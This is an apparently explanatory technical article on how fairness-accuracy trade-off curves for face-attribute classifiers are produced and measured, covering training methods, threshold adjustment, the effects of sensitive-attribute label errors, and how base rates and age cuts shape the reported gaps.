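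In both experiments, the curve from the single network was comparable to the one from the 20 separate networks, and visibly smoother. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a comparison of plotted curves by eye. The paper also plots the soft gap, so the agreement may not hold for thresholded predictions. Results were similar with the equal opportunity gap.

They also list CelebA among the datasets where the single network did better than the one trained for accuracy alone, and suggest that the network learns more from a whole line of weights than from one point. Chance variation between training runs could also explain the result.

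The line covers only the penalties used in training. With α running from 0 to 1, the strongest penalty is λ = 1, and a developer who needs a smaller gap than λ = 1 produces has to train again with a higher maximum. Raising the maximum can also lower accuracy across the whole line. On census income data, accuracy fell as the maximum rose from 1 to 5, and Han and colleagues preferred 1. On a dataset of online comments, they got the best results with maximums of 2 or more. The developer therefore still has to find a suitable range for λ, which may take several training runs.

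One advantage of a single network over a sweep is that a developer can follow one photograph's score as α rises and see when its label flips. In a sweep, the score would also vary because of differences between the separate training runs.

### Giving λ to the network as an input

Loss-conditional training draws the weights in the loss at random and also feeds them to the network, which learns to behave differently for each choice of weights. *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy, 2020) describes the method for image compression, which trades picture quality against file size, and for redrawing photographs in the style of a painting.

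Taufiq and colleagues applied this to fairness. Their network receives the photograph and a value of λ, which goes into two small side networks. These produce a multiplier and an offset for features inside the main network:

new feature = multiplier(λ) × old feature + offset(λ)

Training draws a new λ for every batch and uses it both as an input and as the weight on the fairness penalty, so the network can learn to adjust its features to λ. A feature that responds to make-up, for example, could keep its full strength at a small λ and nearly vanish at a large one. After training, the developer traces the curve by running the test images through the same network with different values of λ.

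On CelebA, this network took about 90 minutes to train, compared with 80 for an ordinary one. When it predicted smiling, with men and women as the groups, the demographic parity gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%. Across all the datasets tested, the single network's curves broadly matched those of separately trained models.

Dosovitskiy and Djolonga's theoretical argument for this equivalence, in *You Only Train Once*, assumes that the network has enough capacity. If one network can represent the best model for every λ, then minimising the average loss over all λ also minimises the loss at each λ. A smaller network has to trade off performance across values of λ, and it will do best at those sampled most often during training. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity assumption is hard to verify in practice.

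They drew λ between 0.000001 and 10, giving each factor of ten the same share of the batches. About three-quarters of the batches therefore had a λ below 0.2, the weakest setting tested in the FFB benchmark for a similar penalty. So if the model lacks the capacity to cover the whole curve, the fair end is likely to degrade first.

An experiment on census income data suggests that a single model with too little capacity can have larger fairness gaps than separately trained models. Before any adjustment, 54% of the separately trained models for equalized odds, and 25% of those for demographic parity, had gaps below the lower edge of the confidence interval around the single model's curve. The main model was a logistic regression, and λ could only rescale and shift its final output. With a positive multiplier, that is the same as moving one threshold for everybody, so the model ranks people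 in the same order at every λ. A separately trained model can change the ranking by giving less weight to a characteristic that differs between the groups, and this difference probably explains much of the single model's shortfall. The CelebA network applied λ to its inner layers, which gives it more flexibility.

According to Sakata and Fukuchi, the single network in the original experiments typically had to be about twice as wide as the separate ones to match them. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights and makes the network slower at classifying each photograph. By contrast, a blended network from You Only Debias Once stays at its original size.

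### Moving the thresholds afterwards

A developer can also train one network for accuracy and then use a different threshold for each group. If women receive more positive predictions, raising their threshold and lowering the men's narrows the gap. FairBayes, an existing method that Sakata and Fukuchi build on, controls both thresholds with a single number. Written with s for that number, and assuming that the scores are accurate probabilities, its formulas for demographic parity come to

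women's threshold = 0.5 + s / (2 × women's share of the data)

men's threshold = 0.5 − s / (2 × men's share of the data)

With 60% women, 40% men and s = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.583 for women and 0.375 for men. The men's threshold moves further from 0.5 because each man is a larger fraction of his group, so changing one man's label narrows the gap by more. At these thresholds, the last changes in either group lower accuracy by 0.1 points for each point of gap they close. So s measures the accuracy lost per point of gap closed, as λ does on a smooth curve. A quick search on held-out images finds the smallest s that brings the gap within the chosen limit, with no retraining.

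The weakness is that the network learns its features without regard to the later adjustment. In June 2026, Sakata and Fukuchi proposed Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, a method that prepares the features for that adjustment. They show that when the limit is loosened from zero, the accuracy regained depends on the images whose labels change back. Changing back an image whose score is far from 0.5 regains the most accuracy, because the strictest thresholds had given it a label that was probably wrong. Among the scores between 0.5 and the strictest threshold, those nearest that threshold are furthest from 0.5 and change back first. Concentrating images' scores there should therefore increase the accuracy regained from the first small loosening of the limit.

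Training does this with two linked objectives. The last layers learn only to predict the target from the current features. The earlier layers learn to keep predictions accurate and to move those in-between scores towards the strictest threshold. The accuracy objective is essential because a steep recovery is of little use if the classifier is much worse at zero gap.

They tested the method with ResNet-18 on CelebA, predicting "attractive", and on UTKFace, predicting whether a person is 30 or older, with men and women as the groups in both. Two of the rival methods, EPO and FairBiNN, need a new network for every setting. EPO steers training towards a chosen ratio between the error and the penalty, while FairBiNN trains some layers for accuracy and others for fairness. Each score below is a hypervolume, the area between a curve and a fixed bad corner of the plot, so larger is better. Scores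 are averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The times are for ten settings on CelebA and exclude tuning.

| Method | Networks for ten settings | Training time | CelebA score | UTKFace score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 10 | 12.7 hours | 0.773 ± 0.060 | 0.846 ± 0.024 |
| FairBiNN | 10 | 6.2 hours | 0.692 ± 0.045 | 0.888 ± 0.024 |
| Loss-conditional training | 1 | 0.5 hours | 0.607 ± 0.146 | 0.748 ± 0.078 |
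| FairBayes | 1 | 0.5 hours | 0.726 ± 0.026 | 0.820 ± 0.020 |
| Guidance to Fairest-Boundary | 1 | 0.8 hours | 0.820 ± 0.005 | 0.858 ± 0.025 |

The new method had the best score on CelebA and came second to FairBiNN on UTKFace. After training, changing the setting took about a twentieth of a second on CelebA. This is a good result for a single network, but the comparison slightly favours the threshold methods. Sakata and Fukuchi selected versions of the two threshold methods by hypervolume on validation images, the same kind of score as in the table, but selected the loss-conditional network by validation loss. They also let λ affect only the small classifier at the end of that network. The comparison did not include You Only Debias Once.

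Thresholds did worse in an earlier comparison by Han and colleagues, where moving the groups' thresholds in steps of 0.05 gave a jagged curve that covered only part of the range. The coarse steps would cause some of that jaggedness, and FairBayes does not use a fixed grid.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that group thresholds require every person's sensitive attribute at prediction time, whereas You Only Debias Once needs it only in training. For a photograph, a person or a program has to decide whether the face belongs to a man or a woman before the classifier can assign a label. With the thresholds above, a score of 0.45 counts as positive for a man and negative for a woman. The June 2026 method also handles only two groups and two labels, and does not yet cover equalized odds.

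### Is a smoother curve a better one?

Han and colleagues write that a smooth frontier implies a stable and robust model. They are right about stability, because a developer can make fine adjustments without sudden jumps. But smoothness is only weak evidence that the curve is in the right place.

A slight change in α changes every weight slightly, so neighbouring points come from nearly the same network and make nearly the same mistakes on the same test images. Separately trained networks share the test images but have their own accidents of training. In this invented example, each method is off by about one point at every setting:

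| Setting (illustrative) | Average gap over many trainings | Four separate networks | One shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The separate networks give a jagged line whose errors cancel out on average, and the jaggedness shows how much a single run can vary. The shared network gives a smooth line that is about a point too low everywhere, which makes the method look fairer than it usually is.

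Adding points from the shared network averages out less error than adding separately trained networks. If 20 separate networks each had an independent error with the 1.1-point standard deviation that FFB found for "smiling", their average error would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, compared with 1.1 for 20 points from one network that all shared the same error. Real cases lie between these extremes because two distant values of α can give quite different networks.

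Several experiments suggest that a curve from one trained model can vary with the training run, the test records and the length of training. Sakata and Fukuchi traced each of their loss-conditional curves on CelebA with one network, and the curves' scores varied more between runs than those of any other method in the table. Taufiq and colleagues took one model trained on the COMPAS reoffending records, split 2,000 test records at random into two parts and drew a curve from each. The curves differed enough at accuracies between 62% and 66% that a reader could have mistaken one for the result of a worse method. When they stopped training a model after 20 passes through the data, instead of allowing up to 1,000, it still produced an entire curve, but in a worse position.

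Smoothness also depends on the size of the network. When Han and colleagues ran their method on CelebA with six architectures, the results for the two smallest, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, fluctuated more as α changed than those for the larger ones. A larger network may therefore be a better choice if fine control matters, but only another training run can show whether its curve would come out in the same place.

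Repeating the training with new seeds and plotting every curve would show the variation between runs, which a single smooth curve hides. Training a few separate networks would show whether the shared one falls short of them. Taufiq and colleagues found that two were usually enough. At the average overhead that Han and colleagues measured, five runs of You Only Debias Once plus two separate networks would require about as much training as nine ordinary runs, less than half as much as their 20-network sweep, which had no repeats.

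## Where do gender and age enter the measurement?

Every curve so far depends on a label for the sensitive attribute. A developer can use this label to compute the penalty during training, to choose a threshold when the classifier makes a prediction, and to measure the gap on the test images. Methods differ in which of these uses they need.

### Training, prediction and evaluation

Evaluation always needs the gender or age label, and any method with a fairness penalty also needs it for the training images. Group-specific thresholds need it for the held-out images used to choose the thresholds and for every new photograph.

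*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is a toolkit that can apply group thresholds to new images using only an estimate of the group. For photographs, it uses a network with two outputs (heads), one for the target and one for the group. The threshold methods in two popular older toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360, need the true group.

| Method | Label needed in training | Label needed for each prediction |
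|---|---|---|
| No fairness treatment | no | no |
| λ sweep, You Only Debias Once, loss-conditional training, FairNVT | yes | no |
| FairBayes | on held-out images only | yes |
| Guidance to Fairest-Boundary | yes | yes |
| Two-headed network | yes | no, the network estimates it |

Labels on held-out images can matter more than labels on training images. A large network may fit its training images almost perfectly. Both groups then have a true positive rate near 100% on those images, so an equal opportunity penalty has little to correct. Delaney and colleagues saw this with a decision tree on census income data, where Fairlearn's method gave 100% accuracy and no equal opportunity gap on the training data, but a gap of 8.8 points on the test data. Setting thresholds on held-out data cut the test gap to 1.1 points and left test accuracy at 81%.

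### How a network can infer the group

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examined methods that use the group label in training but not at prediction. If the group label S can be computed from the other inputs x, so that S = g(x), any rule f(x, S) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which needs only x. A classifier that never receives the label at prediction can therefore still depend on the group, though developers often describe such classifiers as blind to it.

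An example with invented hiring data illustrates the problem. In the data, past hiring depended only on years of experience, and men had more experience. A classifier trained to hire men and women at similar rates, without gender as an input, relied partly on hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary classifier would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men.

A face photograph reveals much more about gender than hair length does. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested whether image networks exploit this. They paired up nine CelebA attributes, with each serving in turn as the target and as the sensitive attribute, which gave 72 pairs. For each pair, they did the following:

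1. Train twelve ResNet50 networks with values of λ from 0 to 30, penalising the squared difference between the groups' mean scores.
2. Freeze each network and record its last-layer features, the 2,048 numbers from which it computes the final score.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from those numbers.
4. Check whether that classifier's accuracy rises with λ, leaving out networks that have collapsed into nearly constant answers.

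In 71 of the 72 pairs, the group tended to become easier to identify from the features as λ grew, even though the penalty is supposed to make predictions independent of the group. The trend was statistically significant in 62 pairs. When the target was "attractive", accuracy in identifying gender rose by about 8 points, to 98%.

A shift in one group's scores can explain this. Suppose f is the raw output of a network trained only for accuracy, with positive values meaning "attractive", and g is a second output that is close to 0 for women and 1 for men. Combine them into a new score:

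F = f + a₁g + a₂

With a₁ = 1.2 and a₂ = −0.5 (invented values), a woman gets a positive prediction if f is above 0.5, and a man if f is above −0.7. The network has one output and one threshold, but in effect it applies a different threshold to each group. Both f and g are weighted sums of the last-layer features, so F is too, and an ordinary network can compute it. Shifting a whole group's scores can narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy because it keeps the ranking within each group, but it works only if the features separate the groups.

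Lohaus and colleagues trained a two-headed network and looked for the values of a₁ and a₂ that made it best imitate each penalised network. For "attractive", the imitation and the penalised network disagreed about as often as two penalised networks trained from different random seeds. They then replaced each person's g in the imitation with the median value for the other group. At the fair end of the curve, this changed the prediction for about 30% of people, compared with only about 7% when retraining with a new seed.

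This is good evidence of different treatment for "attractive", although the swap was made in the imitation, not in the penalised network itself. It doesn't identify which individuals were affected, because retraining alone changes some people's labels. The evidence for "smiling" is much weaker, because the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10 and the swap changed few predictions.

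### What "blind" can mean on a curve

The label "blind" or "no group information at test time" on a curve describes only what the network takes as input, so the network may still use gender or age. A λ sweep and a set of group thresholds can produce similar curves because they have nearly the same effect on the scores.

This can matter legally. Lohaus and colleagues point out that a 1991 amendment to US civil rights law bans different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment-related tests, and argue that a penalised network may amount to the same practice. Some legal scholars consider it safer to use the group in training than to adjust scores afterwards, while others think any training with a fairness constraint shows an intent to treat groups differently. Lohaus and colleagues take the middle position that the answer depends on how the particular system behaves.

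If a network will use the group anyway, using it explicitly has practical advantages. Lohaus and colleagues tried to cut the demographic parity gap between men and women by 80% on eight CelebA targets. The two-headed network succeeded on all eight, but the λ sweep succeeded on only one. This may be partly because they used a squared penalty, whose gradient shrinks as the gap closes. With a smaller network and an unsquared penalty, the sweep always reached the required gap, but its accuracy on "smiling" was 50%, about what a constant answer would score. Delaney and colleagues used the two-headed approach on CelebA attributes related to gender. The average equal opportunity gap fell from 26.4 to 3.9 points, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.8%.

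Some methods try to remove information about the group from the features instead. Tang and colleagues tested FairNVT by training an "attacker" network to recover gender from the features behind its smile predictions. The attacker was right 52% of the time. That figure probably understates how much gender information remains, since answering "woman" for every CelebA image would be right about 57% of the time. The attacker also scored 68% when given only the part of the features devoted to the target, which the full set contains unchanged. Averaging 50 noisy versions of the gender features raised the attacker's accuracy to 92.5%.

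*Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)* (2024) presents as evidence a two-dimensional map of the features in which men and women do not form separate clusters. Reducing so many dimensions to two can easily hide a separation that a linear classifier would find, so the test Lohaus and colleagues used would be more convincing.

A network that ignores the group can still have a large gap between groups. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) tests whether a prediction stays the same when only the sensitive attribute, such as sex, changes in the picture. On CelebA, classifiers that did well on this test did not always have small gaps between groups. Real photographs of men and women differ in more ways than the two versions of an edited picture do.

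### What the labels record

Tang and colleagues count 57% of CelebA's images as women and 43% as men by its "Male" label, and 77% as younger people and 23% as older people by its "Young" label. Wu, Bezold and colleagues point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) that CelebA's creators never described how the labelling company chose the values. There is no stated age at which a person stops being "Young".

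To check CelebA's labels, Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 of the images. They also looked for duplicate photographs of the same face and compared CelebA's labels for the two copies. They then audited the labels against a consensus of two annotators, but only for attributes on which the annotators had initially agreed at least 95% of the time, which excluded "Young".

| Check | Male | Young |
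|---|---|---|
| Images on which two annotators disagreed, out of 1,000 | 23 | 169 |
| Duplicate pairs with conflicting CelebA labels, out of 5,068 | 12 | 190 |
| Wrong CelebA labels in the audit | 4.2% of "Male", 0.18% of "not Male" | not audited |

The gender labels are a fairly reliable record of how people look to annotators, but the age labels are much less reliable. CelebA's "Young" labels conflict on only 3.7% of the duplicate pairs, but this doesn't show that they are accurate, since a labeller with an unusual idea of youth would give both copies the same label.

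Delaney and colleagues warn that groups as coarse as these can hide other inequalities. A yes-or-no label also has no option for unclear cases. In the MIAP dataset, crowdworkers could mark a person's gender presentation as "Unknown". *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports a higher error rate for these people, even after excluding those whose gender was set to "Unknown" because they looked young. The remaining people's faces may have been small or partly covered. In CelebA, such people would be counted in one of the two groups, with no way to tell them apart from the rest.

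### Moving the age cut

UTKFace gives an estimated age in years, so researchers must choose where to divide younger from older people. Tang and colleagues divided them at 35, which splits the images 64% to 36%. On FairFace, which labels age in groups, Lohaus and colleagues tried cuts at 20, 30 and 40.

The choice can change the gap without changing a single prediction. Here is an invented smile classifier tested on 1,000 faces:

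| Age (illustrative) | Faces | Predicted smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| 20 to 34 | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| 35 to 49 | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| 50 and over | 200 | 60 (30%) |

| Cut at age | Younger group | Older group | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| 35 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 50 | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

Age cuts at 20 and 50 give gaps of the same size in opposite directions. The gap probably almost disappears at some cut between 20 and 35, even though the classifier still finds smiles twice as often in people aged 20 to 34 as in teenagers and children. Accuracy is the same at every cut. Two curves for "age" on UTKFace are therefore comparable only if they use the same cut. The cut on CelebA is unknown and can't be changed.

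### The effect of wrong group labels

Let S be a person's true group and L the group in the dataset. Write r₁ for the rate of positive predictions in true group 1 and r₀ for the rate in true group 0. The people labelled 1 are a mixture of the two true groups, and so are the people labelled 0. If label errors are independent of the prediction once the true group is known, the measured rates are

P(Ŷ=1 | L=1) = r₁ × P(S=1 | L=1) + r₀ × P(S=0 | L=1)

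P(Ŷ=1 | L=0) = r₁ × P(S=1 | L=0) + r₀ × P(S=0 | L=0)

Since P(S=0 | L) = 1 − P(S=1 | L), subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = true gap × [P(S=1 | L=1) − P(S=1 | L=0)]

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues prove an equivalent result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019). They write the factor in brackets as 1 − α − β, where α is the share of wrong labels among people labelled 1 and β is the share among people labelled 0.

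In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 images with CelebA's group shares, 10% of the people in each true group have the wrong label. Group 1 is men for gender and younger people for age.

| Sensitive attribute (illustrative error rate) | Truly in group 1, among those labelled 1 | Truly in group 1, among those labelled 0 | Factor | A 20-point gap reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 387 of 444 (87.2%) | 43 of 556 (7.7%) | 0.79 | 15.9 points |
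| Age | 693 of 716 (96.8%) | 77 of 284 (27.1%) | 0.70 | 13.9 points |

The gap shrinks more for age than for gender because the age groups are so unequal in size. Only 77 younger people are wrongly labelled older, but they make up more than a quarter of everyone with that label.

An error rate of 10% is far too high for gender. The error rates that Wu and colleagues found give a factor of 1 − 0.042 − 0.002, or about 0.96, so a true 20-point gap would be measured as about 19 points. For age, 10% is a reasonable guess. Two annotators who make independent mistakes at a rate e disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the images, so a disagreement rate of 16.9% implies an e of about 9%. This assumes that each face has a correct "Young" label, which is debatable.

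For a given attribute, labelling errors multiply the demographic parity gap of every model tested on the same images by the same factor. The errors therefore shrink the gaps without changing which models dominate, and a gap of zero stays zero. They do distort comparisons between attributes, because a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 19 for gender and 14 for age.

They also matter to anyone who sets a limit on the gap, because Lamy and colleagues show that the limit has to shrink by the same factor. To keep the true age gap within 5 points, the developer would have to keep the measured gap within 3.5. The factor of 0.7 is only an estimate, and dividing by it to recover the true gap also magnifies chance variation by a factor of about 1.4.

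For the equal opportunity gap, the same formula applies to images with a positive target label, using the group shares among those images. These shares can be very unequal if the target is correlated with gender. Suppose men make up only 5% of the people with the target attribute, and 10% of each true group again has the wrong gender label. Then only 32% of the people labelled as men are actually men, the factor falls to 0.32, and a true 20-point gap is measured as about 6 points. The equalized odds gap has one factor for positive images and another for negative ones, so different models' gaps can shrink by different proportions, and the models' ranking by this gap can change.

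### When errors depend on the prediction

Independent errors always shrink a gap, but other errors can enlarge it or create one where none exists. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows this with invented loan applications from two neighbourhoods, one rich and one poor, with 100 applicants each. Group a makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and everyone else belongs to group b. An auditor who doesn't know people's groups assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to a and everyone in the poor one to b.

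If the lender approves every rich applicant and no poor ones, the true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points, but the auditor measures a gap of 100. In a second example, the lender slightly favours group b within each neighbourhood, and the auditor measures a gap of 46 points when the true gap is 10. If the auditor's errors were independent, the measured gap would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true gap, or 16 and 4 points in these examples. They aren't independent, because both the auditor's errors and the lender's decisions depend on where people live.

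Something similar could happen with faces if a smile makes people look younger to annotators. Suppose a classifier predicts "smiling" for exactly half of 770 younger people and half of 230 older people, so the true gap is zero. Annotators mislabel 10% of each group, as before, but now every older person they call young is smiling and every young person they call old is not. The counts become:

| Recorded group (illustrative) | People | Predicted smiling |
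|---|---|---|
| Younger | 770 − 77 + 23 = 716 | 385 + 23 = 408 (57%) |
| Older | 230 − 23 + 77 = 284 | 115 − 23 = 92 (32%) |

The measured gap is 25 points. This is an extreme case, but it uses the same error rate that shrank a 20-point gap to 14. If the same errors affect the training labels, the penalty will push the network to correct a gap that doesn't exist, and may create a real one in the other direction. Errors of the opposite kind could hide a real gap.

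Correcting a curve therefore requires knowing both the error rate and whether the errors are more common among positive predictions. This can be checked, for example, by relabelling a random sample of smiling and unsmiling faces in each recorded group. When the group can only be guessed, Chen and colleagues suggest counting each person partly in each group, in proportion to the estimated probabilities, instead of assigning everyone to the more likely one. In their tests, this usually underestimated the gap, but the direction of its error was easier to predict.

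### More than two groups

With several groups, the usual measure is the largest rate minus the smallest. Tang and colleagues define the demographic parity gap this way, and *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) does the same for false positive and false negative rates in face images. The measure depends only on the two extreme groups, so improvements for groups in between don't change it.

Splitting groups into smaller subgroups can widen this gap but cannot narrow it. A group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so at least one subgroup has a rate as high as the whole group's or higher, and at least one has a rate as low or lower.

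Smaller groups also have noisier rates, and the measure picks out the extremes. Suppose a classifier gives a positive prediction to exactly half of every group in the population, and someone tests it on 1,000 images divided equally among the groups. The true gap is zero, but the average measured gap is not:

| Groups (illustrative) | Images per group | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
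| 2 | 500 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 250 | 6.5 points |
| 7 | about 143 | 11 points |
| 14 | about 71 | 20 points |

Crossing FairFace's seven race groups with gender gives fourteen groups. On a test set as large as CelebA's, chance adds much less, about 0.6 points for two equal groups and 1.5 for four.

Delaney and colleagues varied the number of racial groups in census income data by merging the smallest ones. Fairlearn's demographic parity gap was 0.2 points with two groups, 0.7 with three, 1.6 with four and 3.8 with five, all at nearly the same accuracy. OxonFair's gaps were 0.3, 2.1, 1.2 and 1.9 points. The gaps need not rise steadily, because each number of groups requires fitting a new classifier. OxonFair's search time grew from 0.04 seconds to 43 seconds, because each extra group multiplies the combinations of thresholds it must search.

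Gender and age can also be crossed, and separate curves for the two can miss what happens in the crossed groups. In this invented example, each crossed group has 250 people:

| Positive predictions (illustrative) | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Men | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both genders | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The gender and age gaps are both zero, while the gap across the four gender-age groups is 20 points. Zhong and Tandon crossed race with gender in their tabular datasets but used only gender on CelebA. *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (2024) is an exception because it combines "Male" and "Young" on CelebA into one sensitive attribute.

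Crossing gender with age produces smaller groups. If the two were unrelated in CelebA, older men would be about 10% of the images, or about 13 in a training batch of 128, so the penalty would be computed from a very noisy estimate of their mean score. Crossing also increases labeling errors, because an image is in the right group only if both labels are right. With independent error rates of about 2% for gender and 9% for age, roughly 11% of the images would be in the wrong group.

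## How much of the curve comes from the benchmark's correlations?

*Through a fair looking-glass* (Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2022) uses CelebA training images in which annotators marked 68% of the women as attractive but only 28% of the men. A classifier that predicts every label correctly will reproduce this difference, so one with no demographic parity gap must get some labels wrong. The labels therefore determine part of the curve regardless of the network.

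An invented population with similar base rates makes it possible to calculate how large that part is.

| Cell (illustrative) | Share of all images |
|---|---|
| Positive women | 40% |
| Negative women | 18% |
| Positive men | 12% |
| Negative men | 30% |

Women make up 58% of the images and have a base rate of 40/58, or 69.0%. Men make up 42% and have a base rate of 12/42, or 28.6%. The base-rate gap, written δ below, is 40.4 points.

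### The accuracy cost of demographic parity

A perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of δ. To narrow the gap to some smaller value ε, it has to mislabel people, either by marking negative men as positive or by marking positive women as negative. Mislabelling men is cheaper because there are fewer of them, so each one moves his group's rate further. The men's rate has to rise by δ − ε, which gives

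least accuracy cost = smaller group's share × (δ − ε)

Reducing the gap to zero by raising the men's positive-prediction rate lowers accuracy by 0.42 × 40.4, or 17.0 points, to 83%. In every 100 images, 17 of the 30 men with negative labels get a positive prediction. Lowering the women's rate instead would reduce accuracy by 23.4 points, and moving both groups to the overall rate of 52% would reduce it by 19.7.

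No classifier can do better than the formula. If a group's rate of positive predictions differs from its base rate by some amount, at least that share of the group has a wrong prediction. To reduce the gap from δ to ε, the two groups' rates must move by a combined total of at least δ − ε, and each point of movement requires fewer errors in the smaller group. On a plot of accuracy against the gap, this limit is a straight line from 100% accuracy at a gap of 40.4 points to 83% at zero.

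The line is a ceiling on accuracy and doesn't predict how much accuracy a real network will lose. Han and colleagues reported 78.2% accuracy for their unpenalised "attractive" network, which is already below the ceiling of about 83% for a classifier with no gap. Such a network gives many faces intermediate scores. If those scores are accurate, changing the prediction for a face scored 0.5 loses nothing on average, and changing it for a face scored 0.4 loses only a fifth of a correct answer. A perfect classifier loses a full correct answer with each change because all its predictions are right. The images set a lower ceiling than the labels do, but researchers can only estimate it.

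### Base rates in CelebA

Published counts give the base rates for the attributes that appear most often in these curves. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) lists the share of women among the images with each attribute, and *SwordBench* (2026) lists how common several of the attributes are overall. Women make up 65% of the images labeled smiling. Of all the training images, 48.0% are labeled smiling and 58.1% show women, so the base rate of smiling among women is 0.65 × 0.480 / 0.581, or 54%. The same calculation for "attractive" gives 68% for women and 28% for men, which matches what Rajabi and colleagues counted directly. The overall rate for wavy hair, 32%, comes from the label ratios in Han and colleagues' benchmark. Rounding in the published shares could change the calculated gaps between women and men by about a percentage point.

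| Target | Women | Men | Base-rate gap | Least cost of a zero gap | Gap of an unpenalised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 68% | 28% | 40 points | 17 points | 52 points |
| Wavy hair | 45% | 14% | 31 points | 13 points | 34 points |
| Smiling | 54% | 40% | 14 points | 6 points | 14 points |

The last column is from Han and colleagues. Their "attractive" network exaggerated the difference in the labels by about 12 points. Removing that excess need not reduce accuracy measured against the labels, so a curve for this target could show little loss of accuracy at first and a steeper loss once the difference falls below 40 points.

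By contrast, women make up only a quarter of the images labelled "Big nose", so the label is about four times as common among men as among women. The base-rate gap is about 1.4 times the overall share of images with the label. If that share were between 20% and 25%, the gap would be 27 to 34 points, and a classifier that closed it would lose at least 11 to 14 points of accuracy.

The formula behaves differently for age because the age groups are unequal in size. *SwordBench* reports that about 93% of the images labelled "attractive" are also labelled "young", which implies base rates of roughly 61% for younger people and 16% for older people. This gap of 46 points is larger than the one between men and women, but closing it lowers a perfect classifier's accuracy by only about 10 points, since older people are 22% of the images. A reader who doesn't know this could compare the two curves and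 conclude that a method handles age better than gender.

The age gaps are much smaller for the other targets. The unpenalised networks in Han and colleagues' benchmark had gaps of 10 points for wavy hair and 6 for smiling, so a curve for smiling by age has little room to show an improvement in fairness.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

A perfect classifier would have no gap on either of the other two measures, so closing those gaps doesn't require this kind of loss of accuracy. Yet Han and colleagues found equal opportunity gaps between men and women of 36 points for "attractive" and 40 for wavy hair, which come entirely from the networks' errors.

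The correlations in the data still affect those errors. Suppose a network classifies 90% of the faces in the invented population perfectly, and the rest are so blurred that it can only distinguish men from women. The most accurate policy is to mark every blurred woman as positive and every blurred man as negative. Overall accuracy is then 97.0%, but the true positive rate is 100% for women and 90% for men, and the false positive rate is 10% for women and 0% for men. Marking all the blurred faces as positive removes both differences and lowers accuracy to 95.2%. This 1.8-point loss is about a tenth of the loss under demographic parity, and it would be smaller if fewer faces were blurred.

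Unequal image quality can create a trade-off between accuracy and fairness even when the base rates are equal. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) studies a setting in which half of each group is positive, but the features separate positives from negatives less cleanly in one group. In one of its examples, the two classes have bell-shaped scores centred on 1 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold halfway between the centres gives a true positive rate of 93%. In a hypothetical second group (not from the paper) with centres only two standard deviations apart, the best threshold would give 84%. Moving only that group's threshold to raise the rate to 93% would increase its error rate from 16% to 19%.

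Dutta and colleagues also prove that for a fair classifier that looks suboptimal on the given data, there are always "ideal" distributions on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. The proof doesn't establish that these distributions describe the real population. Their more practical finding is a condition under which collecting more features separates the disadvantaged group's classes better and eases the trade-off. Sharper or larger face photographs might have this effect, so some of the accuracy loss on Han and colleagues' curves may come from their very small images.

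### Changing the mix of test images

Accuracy depends on how many test images fall in each cell, and changing the mix can reverse a trade-off without changing a single prediction. Here are two invented classifiers tested on the same population:

| Cell (illustrative) | Share of images | Accuracy without a penalty | Accuracy with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive women | 40% | 95% | 88% |
| Negative women | 18% | 70% | 80% |
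| Positive men | 12% | 60% | 75% |
| Negative men | 30% | 95% | 88% |
| **Overall, with these shares** | | **86.3%** | **85.0%** |
| **Overall, with equal cells** | | **80.0%** | **82.8%** |

The penalty narrows the equal opportunity gap from 35 points to 13. In the test with the original cell shares, it also lowers accuracy by 1.3 points, so both classifiers belong on the frontier. In the test with equal cells, the penalised classifier is both fairer and more accurate, so it dominates the other. The gaps are the same in both tests because each true positive rate uses images from only one cell.

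The demographic parity gap does change with the mix. Moving from the original shares to equal cells reduces it from 54 points to 30 for the unpenalised classifier and from 37 to 10.5 for the penalised one. Equal cells remove the base-rate gap, so demographic parity no longer requires predictions that differ from the labels.

The penalty lowers accuracy by 7 points in the two common cells and raises it by an average of 12 points in the two rare ones (negative women and positive men). The rare cells make up 30% of the test set. If they made up 37% and kept their relative sizes, the two classifiers would be equally accurate. Above that share, the penalized classifier would be more accurate, so the result can reverse even if the test set isn't evenly balanced.

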